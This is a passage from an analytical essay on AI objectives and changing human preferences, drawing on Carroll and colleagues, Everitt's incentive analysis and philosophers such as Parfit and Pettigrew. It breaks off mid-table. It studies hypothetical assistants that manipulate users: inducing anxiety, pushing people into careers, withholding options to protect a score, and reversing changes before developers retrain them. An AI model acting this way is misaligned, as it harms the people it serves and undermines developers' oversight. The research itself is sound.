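Lock-in could also happen without anyone wanting it, and without an AI whose score depends on keeping people as they are. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose one such case, in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly shift.

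Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ people, all estimating the same unknown number. At every step, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's current estimates, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines their own measurements with the broadcast, giving the broadcast a weight $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

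The problem is that people treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They count those estimates twice, the AI learns the result, and everyone counts it again. Each round trip multiplies the weight of the old evidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in to a false estimate is certain when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

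Recycled evidence then grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The new measurements soon have almost no influence, so the errors in the early ones become permanent. At or below the threshold, the estimates converge to the truth. Qiu and colleagues checked this by running 15 simulations at each of several settings. The group's belief moved towards the true value when the product was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

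With 100 people, crossing the threshold takes weights of only just over 0.1 on each side, and with weights of 0.2 the old evidence quadruples on every round trip. But as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition. The model also leaves out that people check facts and that AI systems can acquire some abilities without learning them from people.

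To test whether something similar happens with beliefs in ordinary language, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people and an authority whom those people consult. The authority saw everyone's statements and broadcast a summary, and the people revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included population decline and the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another model rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg's legacy, opinions that started in two camps were tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

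This shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of one model that are told to consult an authority. The simulated people never receive any evidence, so it doesn't show whether the resulting beliefs would resist it. Qiu and colleagues list evidence among the things a more realistic simulation should include.

Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, which contains nearly 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and looked mainly at the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They expected diversity to fall over time, and to turn downwards suddenly whenever a model version trained on more recent human data replaced an older one.

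The overall trend in diversity among these value-laden concepts was downwards in conversations with GPT-4 and upwards in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The evidence on new versions is stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates with data, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and how long they had been using the site. All six measures then pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

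Gradual social trends are unlikely to cause a sudden turn at the date of a switch. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data. It may be better at some tasks and refuse others, so users may bring it different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur and call their evidence preliminary. The measure also tracks what people write about, which is only loosely connected to what they believe. Someone who asks a chatbot fewer questions about religion may be as open to changing their mind about it as before.

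The loop and the current-preference objective also affect people differently. In the simulations, many people changed their minds as they moved toward agreement, and some moved to the opposite end of the scale. An AI that freezes preferences would have tried to prevent these changes. Changing the objective would not stop the loop, which needs only mutual trust and repeated training. The law student's assistant may never learn from anyone again after taking its snapshot, so breaking the loop would not help the student.

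*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a similar loop but locates the problem in people themselves, because models shape their behaviour before anyone records it as human data. The paper calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown" and lists conditions that researchers could measure, including how similar different models' outputs are, how far the models adapt to each user, and how often people act on their advice.

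Adapting to each user may help preserve diversity across a population. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how writers adjust their language to an AI assistant, and finds that a shared assistant can drive diversity to low levels, while personalised ones can preserve it. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about beliefs, because personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, a single user with a single AI gets locked in when $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. A population of such users could remain very diverse. Similarly, assistants that froze each user's initial preferences would preserve the differences between users, so a measure of diversity across the population would not detect that anyone had stopped changing.

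## When today's preferences reward changing the person

The law student's assistant blocks the music course because a change in the student's preferences would lower its score. The same objective can also reward the AI for changing the person. This happens when $V_0(\theta_1)$ is greater than $V_0(\theta_0)$, meaning that the person would do more of what they value today if they came to value something else.

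Carroll and colleagues explain that this can happen because the outcomes someone scores highest today may come with, or even require, a different preference state. Scoring by $\theta_0$ leaves the person's later preferences out of the score, but reaching those outcomes may still involve a change in preferences.

### Derek becomes a poet

Their main example, the "writer's curse", adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if the life wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it.

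Under the current-preference objective, the assistant's best plan is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues rate each step of this life at −10 by his later preferences. Suppose Derek today rates each step as a poet at 10, and would rate his present life at 0 both now and later. Ten steps of poetry then add 100 points to the assistant's score, while Derek's ratings at the time total −100.

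An assistant with the real-time objective would leave Derek alone, because it would count the −10s. So the remedy creates an influence incentive here that the original objective didn't have. A short planning horizon doesn't remove this incentive. The law student's assistant had no reason to interfere with only ten weeks left, but pushing Derek is the best plan even for an assistant that looks one step ahead.

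The objective doesn't reward Derek's unhappiness, and it penalises it only if it affects his output. Suppose the unhappy Derek stays away from his desk on four steps out of ten. The assistant then loses 4 points per step on average, so it gains from any way of getting him writing again that loses fewer points than that. It could help him enjoy poetry or nag him, and the objective favours whichever loses fewer points.

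An assistant that re-reads Derek's preferences would stop pushing him toward poetry once he disliked the life. But if he then gave up poetry and his old ambition returned, the assistant would start pushing again, and Derek could keep taking up poetry and quitting for years.

### Why the gap has no limit

Let $g$ be the score that today's Derek gives to each step as a poet, and let $-m$ be the score he gives it once he is one. Over $H$ steps after the change, the two objectives give

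$$U_{CP} = gH \qquad\qquad U_{RT} = -mH$$

The difference is $(g+m)H$. Since $m$ doesn't appear in the current-preference score, raising it from 10 to 10,000 doesn't change the assistant's plan. This is why Carroll and colleagues say the result can be arbitrarily bad by the real-time objective.

A designer could limit every score to between $-B$ and $B$. The gap would then be at most $2B$ per step, but it would still grow with the number of steps. The limit would also apply only to the scores, so Derek could be just as miserable as before.

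Like the real-time objective, comparing the two totals relies on the contested assumptions that moments add up and that points mean the same thing at different times. Carroll and colleagues accept that real-time scores are an imperfect yardstick, but they still think it undesirable for an AI to make someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has. A weaker criticism doesn't need these assumptions. By his own later ranking, Derek would rather have his old life at every step, yet the objective counts each step as a success.

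### Drinking more water

Derek's change of mind doesn't raise the assistant's score, but in the next example the change in preferences does. Carroll and colleagues reuse the name Charlie for a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target. His AI can do nothing, or it can raise his target to three or four units by making him more anxious about dehydration.

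| Charlie's target | What he drinks | Daily score by his original preferences | Daily score by his preferences at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 unit | −1 | −1 |
| 3 units | 2 units | 0 | −5 |

With a target of three, Charlie drinks exactly the amount he currently wants to drink, so this plan is the best one under the current-preference objective. The −5 combines his disappointment at missing the new target with his anxiety. If missing a target by one unit still lowers his rating by 1 point, the anxiety accounts for the other 4. Over 30 days with the new target, the AI scores 0 instead of −30, while Charlie's own ratings total −150 instead of −30.

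Carroll and colleagues concede that the example is implausible. Few people miss their targets so regularly. But people who set their watches five minutes fast use the same method on themselves, and an AI could learn that people who aim higher get closer to what they originally wanted.

This case gets worse if the AI re-reads Charlie's preferences. When his target is three units, he drinks two but wants three, and the way to get him to drink three is to raise his target to four. An AI with a permanent snapshot of his preferences would stop at a target of three.

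### Serving clickbait

In the clickbait example, an AI that judges outcomes by a snapshot of a trusting user's taste keeps serving clickbait even after the clickbait has disillusioned the user. Under the real-time objective, an AI that replans at every step serves news if it looks at least two steps ahead, because it accounts for how the user will rate the next recommendation after losing trust. Looking further ahead doesn't help with a snapshot, because it only adds more steps at which clickbait scores well.

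### Direct gains, means and side effects

Changing a person's preferences can raise an AI's score directly or indirectly. An AI with the real-time objective gains directly from converting Bob, because his new preferences produce the higher scores. Judging by today's preferences removes this kind of gain. But an AI can still gain indirectly by raising Charlie's target, because his new preferences lead him to drink more, which his original preferences reward.

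The news reader's disillusionment is a side effect, because clickbait scores well by the snapshot whether or not the reader loses trust. Derek's dislike of poetry is also a side effect if it doesn't change how much he writes.

The definition of an influence incentive can cover all of these, because its only requirement is that every best policy makes preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive. An AI has one over a person's preferences if its effect on those preferences changes its score.

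To check for one, take the AI's best policy and some alternative decision $d$. Then imagine that the person's preferences develop as they would have after $d$, while the AI's decision has all its other effects as usual. There is an instrumental control incentive if this changes the expected total under every best policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{\theta_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

$U$ is the total score, and $U_{\theta_d}$ is what it would be if the preferences alone had responded to $d$. The definition covers one decision, but choosing a whole policy at the start counts as a single decision.

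If Charlie's AI gave its warnings about dehydration but his target stayed at two, he would drink one unit instead of two, and the AI's daily score would fall from 0 to −1. The AI therefore has an instrumental control incentive over his preferences. If the other AI served clickbait but the user's trust survived, its score by the snapshot would stay the same, so it has no such incentive, even though every best policy leaves the user disillusioned.

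The narrower definition also covers a case that the comparison with inaction misses. Suppose the assistant leaves out a music course that the law student would never have found alone. With 40 weeks left, the assistant expects 40 points if the student stays in law. If the student's preferences developed as they would have after taking the course, the expected total would be $0.75 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 8 = 32$. The assistant therefore gains from its control over what the student comes to want.

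| Case | How the preferences matter to the score | Influence incentive? | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting Bob, real-time objective | They determine the later scores | Yes, from three steps on | Yes |
| Raising Charlie's target, snapshot | They change what he drinks | Yes | Yes |
| Serving clickbait, snapshot | They don't | Yes | No |
| Omitting a course the student wouldn't have found, snapshot | They change what the student studies | No | Yes |

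### A recommender scored by the original user

Everitt and colleagues prove that the path test for instrumental goals also determines whether a causal influence diagram allows an instrumental control incentive. They apply it to a system that recommends posts and earns a point per click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to show posts that stir up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

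Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's original preferences makes the predictions, so later changes in opinion can't affect the score. For this to work, the model has to predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

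This is close to a current-preference objective for a news feed. It removes the incentive to change the user's opinions to get clicks, but it gives the system no reason to avoid changing them. If the original user would click on an inflammatory or clickbait post, the system scores a point for showing it, whatever the post does to the user's opinions.

Removing only the instrumental control incentive makes sense if side effects are usually less harmful than changes that benefit the AI. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) formalizes this assumption as a condition called stability. Carroll and colleagues argue that many real settings don't appear to meet it, and cite that paper's own simulated recommender system as an example. They add that stability would be hard to check in practice.

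### Did Derek get what he asked for?

A defender of the current-preference objective can reply that the assistant gave Derek what he wanted. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and now he is an unhappy poet. On this view, he had already accepted the −10 per step. Carroll and colleagues label the assistant's behaviour undesirable, but they say that such labels are their own judgements and that readers may disagree. They call Charlie's case hard to assess.

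The reply is fairly convincing for Derek as described, because he isn't mistaken about his goal and has put it above his happiness. It still leaves open whether he was entitled to make that sacrifice on behalf of his later self.

A real assistant would have to learn Derek's ambition from what he says and does, and might misread it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that learned reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. In its simple example, even slightly confusing the two leads to severe misalignment. Suppose only 3 of Derek's 10 points are for writing poems and the other 7 are for the recognition he expects. If nobody reads the poems, the assistant still scores 10 points per step, although today's Derek would give that life 3.

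The reply is weaker for Charlie, who wanted to drink more water but didn't ask to be anxious. The designer could count his anxiety as part of the state of the world. If today's Charlie minds it as much as the later Charlie does, a target of three would then score −4 a day instead of 0. Doing nothing scores −1, so the AI would leave him alone. The same change wouldn't protect Derek, because he has said he would accept being unhappy.

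The defender's argument is weaker still for clickbait. A click shows that a headline caught the user's attention, but the user may never have wanted a feed full of such headlines. The defender assumes that satisfying a recorded preference is the same as serving the person's values. Tan and colleagues call this general outlook the "preferentist" approach to alignment and dispute that preferences adequately represent human values.

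Even Derek, who asked to be a poet, didn't ask the assistant to push him, and he had lived with his ambition for some time without acting on it. The objective can partly account for this, because a reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores the AI's actions as well as their results. If Derek gave −20 to every push, the assistant would lose more by pushing than it gained from the poetry.

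But the function doesn't include the next preference state, $\theta_{t+1}$, so Derek can't directly give a low score to becoming someone who hates poetry. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express wishes about influence only indirectly. Unless the designer counts Derek's later feelings as part of the world, a man who wants to write only as long as he loves it will get the same push as a man who is willing to write even if it makes him miserable.

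## How much authority present preferences have

Derek put poetry above his later happiness. Under the current-preference objective, only his present preferences have authority, so he can sacrifice that happiness even though his later self will hate the result. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people may treat their own future this way. But most of them write about people who choose for themselves, and some of their arguments fail when a helper chooses instead.

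### Consent and later approval

One reason to favour today's preferences is that the person who has them can still refuse. Kant held that we must never treat rational beings merely as a means. Parfit (2002) takes this to mean, in part, that we must never treat them in ways to which they could not consent. Kant's example is a lying promise, which the victim can't agree to without knowing that it is a lie. Alice is in a similar position if her assistant secretly soothes away her worries about her health. She can't agree beforehand to what she doesn't know about, and her approval afterwards results from the soothing.

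But this argument also counts against freezing preferences. The law student never agreed to an assistant leaving the music course off the list. A high score isn't consent either, since someone who gives 10 points to being fit hasn't agreed to every method of getting them fit. The argument supports asking people before trying to change them or keep them the same, and the current-preference objective doesn't require asking.

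Another advantage of today's preferences is that the AI has not yet influenced them. This matters because people often come to approve of whatever they chose. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Deborah, who can try to become pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around age forty. Waiting would avoid this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love that child so much that she would not swap them for any other. Her later self would then approve of the choice, yet few people would see this as a reason not to wait.

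The advantage lasts only until the AI has had time to influence the person, and other influences shaped their preferences before that. Tan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum for the point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression. A woman whose family always told her that university was not for her may sincerely not want to go. A snapshot of her preferences would protect this one from the AI, but it would also make it the standard for the rest of her life.

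### Precommitment

People sometimes ask others to hold them to what they want now. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster regarded Ulysses as imperfectly rational, because he knows his weakness and uses the ropes to do what a perfectly rational man could do without them.

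In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives the more ordinary example of someone who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend may ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgement, as extreme pain or temptation can. But Parfit thinks most of us believe that a person whose judgement isn't clouded can always release others from a promise made to them, whatever the promise said. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

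Alice's instruction to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food has the same form as the general's order, so the assistant can't tell from the wording what it should do. If she asks for fast food because of a craving, the assistant is in the position of the friend with the cigarettes. If she asks because her test results have improved and she has thought it over, she is more like the general. An assistant that scores the meal by her earlier preferences would treat both cases the same way.

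The objective also does much more than precommitment can justify. Ulysses chose which desire to guard against, and he needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the Sirens. A permanent snapshot protects all of a person's preferences over the whole planning horizon, even if the person never asked for that, just as the law student never asked to be kept in law.

### The Russian nobleman

Another of Parfit's cases does not depend on clouded judgement. A young nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his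 corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit argues that she could plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise. He assumes that a life can contain successive selves, because the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later stages can weaken. He also assumes that only the self who received a promise can waive it. If losing his ideals has replaced the young man with a later self, nobody is left to release her. By the same argument, nobody could release an AI that had promised to serve a person's earlier preferences.

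In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) accepts these views about promises for the sake of argument and uses them to challenge the example. On Parfit's account, people can bind only themselves, so the young man can't give away land that will belong to a later self. The wife will also have changed over what Beck takes to be about twenty years, and may no longer be the self who promised. If only some of the connections have weakened, she is still partly bound, but her husband is still partly entitled to release her. Beck also argues that the change of self would make her the young man's widow, but the document requires a wife's consent.

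The first objection is the most serious for a permanent snapshot. The argument works only if the middle-aged man is a different person when he asks for release but the same person when he loses the land. An AI that spent a person's money according to their old preferences would face the same difficulty. Beck's point about the wife doesn't apply so easily to an AI, because a stored snapshot stays the same for twenty years.

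The example may also be persuasive partly because of the young man's ideals. In a milder version from Pettigrew, Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension payments to effective charities, though he expects that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Wanting to help one's children is not corrupt, and it is much less clear that today's Fernando should be able to stop his older self from giving them the money.

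### Whether the present is special

Thomas Nagel bases his defence of prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) on the idea that the present is only one time among others that are equally real. If I will have a reason to speak Italian next summer, I have a reason to learn it now, whether or not I want to. Someone who denied this would be treating his future as if it were not his own. If Nagel is right, it is arbitrary to judge decades of someone's life by the preferences they had at one moment.

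The argument is harder to apply when a person's values change. Parfit quotes Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Nagel allows two responses. The young man may be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he ignores them, or he may treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep his options open for middle age.

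Parfit uses this example against the self-interest theory, which gives equal weight to all of a person's present and future desires. The theory would require the young man to avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his more conservative later self, unless his present and future desires, weighed equally, favoured signing. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give values one considers contemptible the same weight as values one considers justified. Even someone who expects to grow wiser has no reason to weigh them equally. If he can already predict a particular change of mind and believes the later view is better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already.

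Parfit also argues that the self-interest theory can't explain why past desires don't count. Suppose someone has worked and paid for fifty years to save Venice, then stops caring about it. If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, he may have to keep paying for something he no longer wants. If he can ignore the desire because it is past, timing does matter, and it is harder to explain why he must give future desires the same weight as present ones.

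On the rival present-aim theory, each person should act on the aims they have at the time. Because this applies afresh at every moment, the theory gives today's preferences no special authority over later ones, though it may seem to support scoring by them. If by Friday the law student wants to be a musician, then on Friday they should pursue music. The theory therefore fits an AI that re-reads the student's preferences better than one that keeps a permanent snapshot.

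Parfit's argument about values depends on whose values they are. The young man can't sincerely call his future values worthless and also give them equal weight, but a helper who doesn't share his convictions can give them equal weight without contradiction, or can suspect that the later man will be right. Parfit holds that when deciding what would be best for someone, we should give equal weight to all parts of their life. We may still think it wrong to override their present desires, but that is because it would infringe their autonomy.

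Autonomy is probably the best basis for giving present preferences authority over a helper. But it gives authority to whatever preferences the person has at the time, so the law student's preferences have authority today and the musician's will have it next year. A helper would also show little respect for the person's autonomy if it followed their preferences at each stage while covertly preventing the law student from becoming a musician.

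### Weighing one self against another

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and prefer being married if they don't. Bykvist argues that a prudent choice should take into account how you feel about a life while you are leading it, and ignore what you would think of it if you weren't.

One of Pettigrew's hypothetical examples shows how this differs from scoring by present preferences. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which would frustrate her as she is now. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her today.

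| Career | Score by her present values | Score by the values she would have in that career |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 4 | 9 |

By her present values, she should choose conservation. If only her feelings while leading each life count, she should join the police. Pettigrew defends a compromise in which the decision depends on a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. If her present values have weight $w$ and the values she would have in the career have weight $1-w$, police work scores

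$$4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w$$

and conservation scores 8 at any weight. She should join the police if $w$ is below 0.2.

The weighted average needs a common scale for different selves' preferences, but the current-preference objective does not. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, sees a deeper problem, because preferences that differ between possible lives give no stable standard for comparing those lives. Tan and colleagues object that dividing a person into time slices ignores the practical unity that makes them one person.

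Giving any weight to later values also restores some of an AI's reward for steering people's preferences. If an AI could deepen Aneri's taste for conformity until she gave police work 14, police work would rank first at any weight below 0.6. Bykvist's principle concerns what a person ought to do for their own sake. An AI that used it to choose which preferences to give someone could favour converting Bob, as the real-time objective does.

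Pettigrew also defends giving some weight to past preferences. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier selves earned her a university place through hard work, but they did that work for the sake of music. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother made sacrifices for her education and wanted her to go to university. If Roshni may take her late grandmother's wishes into account, he argues, then Blandine may take her own past wishes into account. He goes further with a "Beneficiary Principle", under which a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves owes those selves' preferences some weight.

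An obvious objection is that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine is like a group made up of her selves at different times, and that the earlier members never changed their minds. This will not convince someone who thinks of her as one person who has reconsidered. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody may give you a book and then take your money for it. Pettigrew points out that Nozick's central complaint is about enforcing such obligations. This matters for an AI assistant because Blandine might owe something to her past selves without the assistant having any right to enforce the obligation. A permanent snapshot of her preferences would also give those selves all of the weight, whereas Pettigrew argues only for giving them some.

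### Desires that depend on their own survival

Some desires are conditional on the person still having them later. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the Moon rises, but only if one still wants to swim then. Other desires have no such condition. In another of Parfit's examples, he hears a stranger on a train describe her ambitions and comes to want her to succeed, though he knows that his desire won't last. If people believe that death is the end, their desires about what happens after it can't depend on their still having them.

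The current-preference objective treats every desire as unconditional, because it scores each step with $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which doesn't depend on what the person wants at step $t$. If the person wants a moonlit swim now, the swim adds to the score even if they no longer want it later and have to be dragged into the water. To account for desires that are conditional on the person still having them, the score also has to depend on $\theta_t$. The designer then has to choose between at least two ways of counting a desire the person no longer has.

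| When the Moon rises | Reward satisfied desires | Penalise frustrated desires |
|---|---|---|
| The person still wants to swim and does | 1 | 0 |
| The person still wants to swim but can't | 0 | −1 |
| The person no longer wants to swim | 0 | 0 |

An AI that is rewarded for satisfied desires gains a point by preserving the desire to swim when it can arrange the swim. If frustrated desires are penalized and the AI can't arrange the swim, it gains a point by removing the desire.

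The same problem arises if the law student wants to study law only for as long as the wish lasts. If the assistant is rewarded for satisfied desires, it gains nothing by enrolling an unwilling student in law, so it has no reason to override a change of mind. But it still loses points if the student switches to music, so it has the full incentive to block the course. If the assistant is instead penalized for frustrated desires, it loses no points when the student switches, so it allows the course. But if no law school would admit the student, the assistant would gain by talking them out of the ambition.

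A designer could make the AI indifferent to whether a desire lasts by giving a lapsed desire the score it would have earned if it had lasted. This requires estimating events that never happened. The designer also has to find out which desires are conditional, and people's choices alone may not show this. Parfit suggests asking people directly whether they would want something even if they later stopped wanting it. When people want something mainly for the satisfaction it will give them, he expects many of those desires to be conditional. These probably include most of the desires behind clicks on a news feed.

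Even an unconditional desire may lose its authority once it has gone. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, regardless of what he might want later. He then lost the desire, though he thought no less of poetry. He notes that most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. An assistant that relied permanently on a snapshot of the young Parfit's preferences would act as if he still had that reason.

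### Experiences people can't judge in advance

Scoring a future by a person's present preferences assumes that the person can already evaluate that future. L. A. Paul denies this for some experiences in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Becoming a parent may teach people something they can't learn any other way, and it may also change what they care about most. She argues that before having a child, people don't know what the experience will be like for them, so they can't assign it a value as standard decision theory requires.

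Pettigrew, who has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, has seen some of his friends come to value time with their new child above time with their friends. One could use such observations to reply to Paul, by treating the value of parenthood as uncertain and taking an average. If 70% of similar people give it 10 and the rest give it −5, the expected value is 5.5. Paul objects that choosing on the basis of statistics about others is inauthentic. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become.

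A reward function assigns a number to a life in music even if the person has no idea what such a life is like. The law student's 0.2 points for a week of music may be little more than a guess. Suppose an accurate figure, given the same priorities, would be 0.9. A switch to music would then lose only 4 points over 40 weeks, or 1 point on average at a 25% chance of switching, and blocking the course would no longer raise the score. But an assistant that blocked the course because of the guess would remove the best opportunity to correct that guess.

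Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love music can't yet give a music lover's reasons. She may rely partly on reasons she already understands, such as wanting a good grade, while sensing that there is more to music than she can appreciate. Callard calls these mixed reasons "proleptic".

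If the law student is an aspirant, the objective undervalues the course. It counts a switch to music as a loss, even though part of the student's purpose was to let music matter more to them. The 3 points for the course reflect only what the student can already appreciate about it. Growth can also lead to disappointment, as it does for Cheragh in another of Pettigrew's examples. She knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards, and that the novel will meet her present standards but not the new ones. An AI with a snapshot of her old standards would count the finished novel as a success, and might have a reason to keep her from learning enough to throw it away.

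Callard's account doesn't show that aspirants are always right. A recruit to a cult may also sense what seems to be a deeper truth and work hard to appreciate it. If aspirants could answer any criticism by saying that they don't yet grasp the value they're pursuing, nobody could warn the recruit. The account explains how people can take part in changing their own values, but we still need a way to tell a good change from a bad one.

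### What makes a change of mind legitimate

Tan and colleagues distinguish several ways preferences change. When people learn facts or think harder about what they want, an AI can try to serve the preferences they would have if they were better informed. But people's values can also drift, adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, or change because they choose a new way of life. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that designers would need to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones to prevent undesirable shifts, and add that it isn't obvious how to do this.

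Nora Ammann, whose 2023 work on value change Carroll and colleagues cite, looks at how a change comes about. Roughly, she considers a change more likely to be legitimate if the person takes an active part in it and can still question it and change course. By this standard, Diana might pass if she can tell her trainer to stop, while Bob would fail if exposure to conspiracy theories left him unable to consider other views. Carroll and colleagues gave the two cases identical numbers, so the difference must come from facts the reward functions leave out.

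Tan and colleagues propose that AI assistants should meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate and agree on, instead of matching any set of preferences. People already judge human advisers this way. A tutor whose student asks which electives fit the timetable should list all of them, even if one might lead the student to give up law for music. The tutor doesn't need to decide whether the present student's preferences or the future musician's have more authority.

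A skilled persuader can satisfy a test like Ammann's and still decide what someone ends up wanting. Suppose an assistant tells the law student only true things, answers every question and never applies pressure, but mentions only unemployed musicians and leaves out the contented ones. The student takes part in the reasoning and could change course at any time. To object to this selection, we have to say what the student ought to have heard, and that depends partly on what is worth caring about. A rule about the process therefore can't settle which changes in preference are legitimate without some judgement about values.

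Agreed standards for assistants could supply that judgement, but they would reflect the values of the people who agreed on them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. When most people thought women didn't belong at university, they might have agreed that a good adviser should steer a young woman away from it. If AI systems applied such a standard to everyone who asked for advice, fewer people might come to question it.

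## Repairs that keep today's preferences as the standard

A designer who wants to keep judging the future by today's preferences can still change how often the AI reads them, what it predicts about the person, how far ahead it looks, and whether the preferences also cover changes in the person. The law student example, in which a week of law is worth 1 point and a week of music 0.2, is a useful test for each repair. The music course is worth 3 points and has a 25% chance of leading the student to switch to music. The assistant loses 1 point for blocking the course, but blocking it raises the expected score if more than 20 weeks remain.

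### Reading the preferences again

The assistant could re-read the student's preferences every week, or its developers could retrain the reward model regularly, so that its plans soon reflect a real change. If a friend persuades the reluctant student to go to a concert and the student comes to love music, the assistant's next plan supports music.

But when the student asks about electives, the calculation is the same as before. The student still preferred law at the latest reading, so with 40 weeks to go the assistant blocks the course, and at the next reading the student still prefers law. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, who may keep saying he wants to stay a conspiracy theorist once an AI has locked him in as one. Developers who see only the readings can't tell whether the assistant froze a student's preferences or they had already settled.

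Re-reading can even lead to more blocking. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a horizon set by the length of an episode, which runs out, from one set by planning depth, which moves forward with the AI. Suppose the college offers the music course again in week 25. An assistant whose plan ends at week 40 has 15 weeks left, so it expects to lose only 3 points if the student enrols, and it allows the course. An assistant that makes a new 40-week plan every week blocks the course every time the college offers it.

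If developers retrain less often, an AI also has time to undo a change before anyone records it. In the example, each attempt to argue a student back to law loses the assistant 1 point and works a quarter of the time. If the assistant tries once a week and the odds stay the same, 68% of the students who switched are back in law after four weeks, and 97% after twelve. Developers who retrained the model every four weeks could miss about two-thirds of these changes.

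Measuring preferences frequently has a different problem, because asking people what they want can affect what they want. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain. A student who is unsure about studying law might come to want it more if they have to confirm that choice every week.

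Re-reading a person's preferences also counts every change it detects, legitimate or not. A weekly reading treats a considered change of mind the same as a shift caused by a miserable week before exams.

### Planning as if the person will not change

Blocking pays because the assistant predicts that a student who comes to love music will study less law. A designer could remove that prediction. TI-ignoring agents already plan as if their own later actions would follow their present goal, and the designer could extend this to the person. The assistant would then plan as if everything the student does later will follow from today's preferences. Instead of predicting the next state of the world from the student's preferences at each step, it uses

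$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_0, a_t)$$

The plan no longer contains a student who has switched, so the expected loss from the course is zero and blocking has nothing to prevent. Over 40 weeks, the scores by today's preferences are:

| | Allow the course | Block the course |
|---|---|---|
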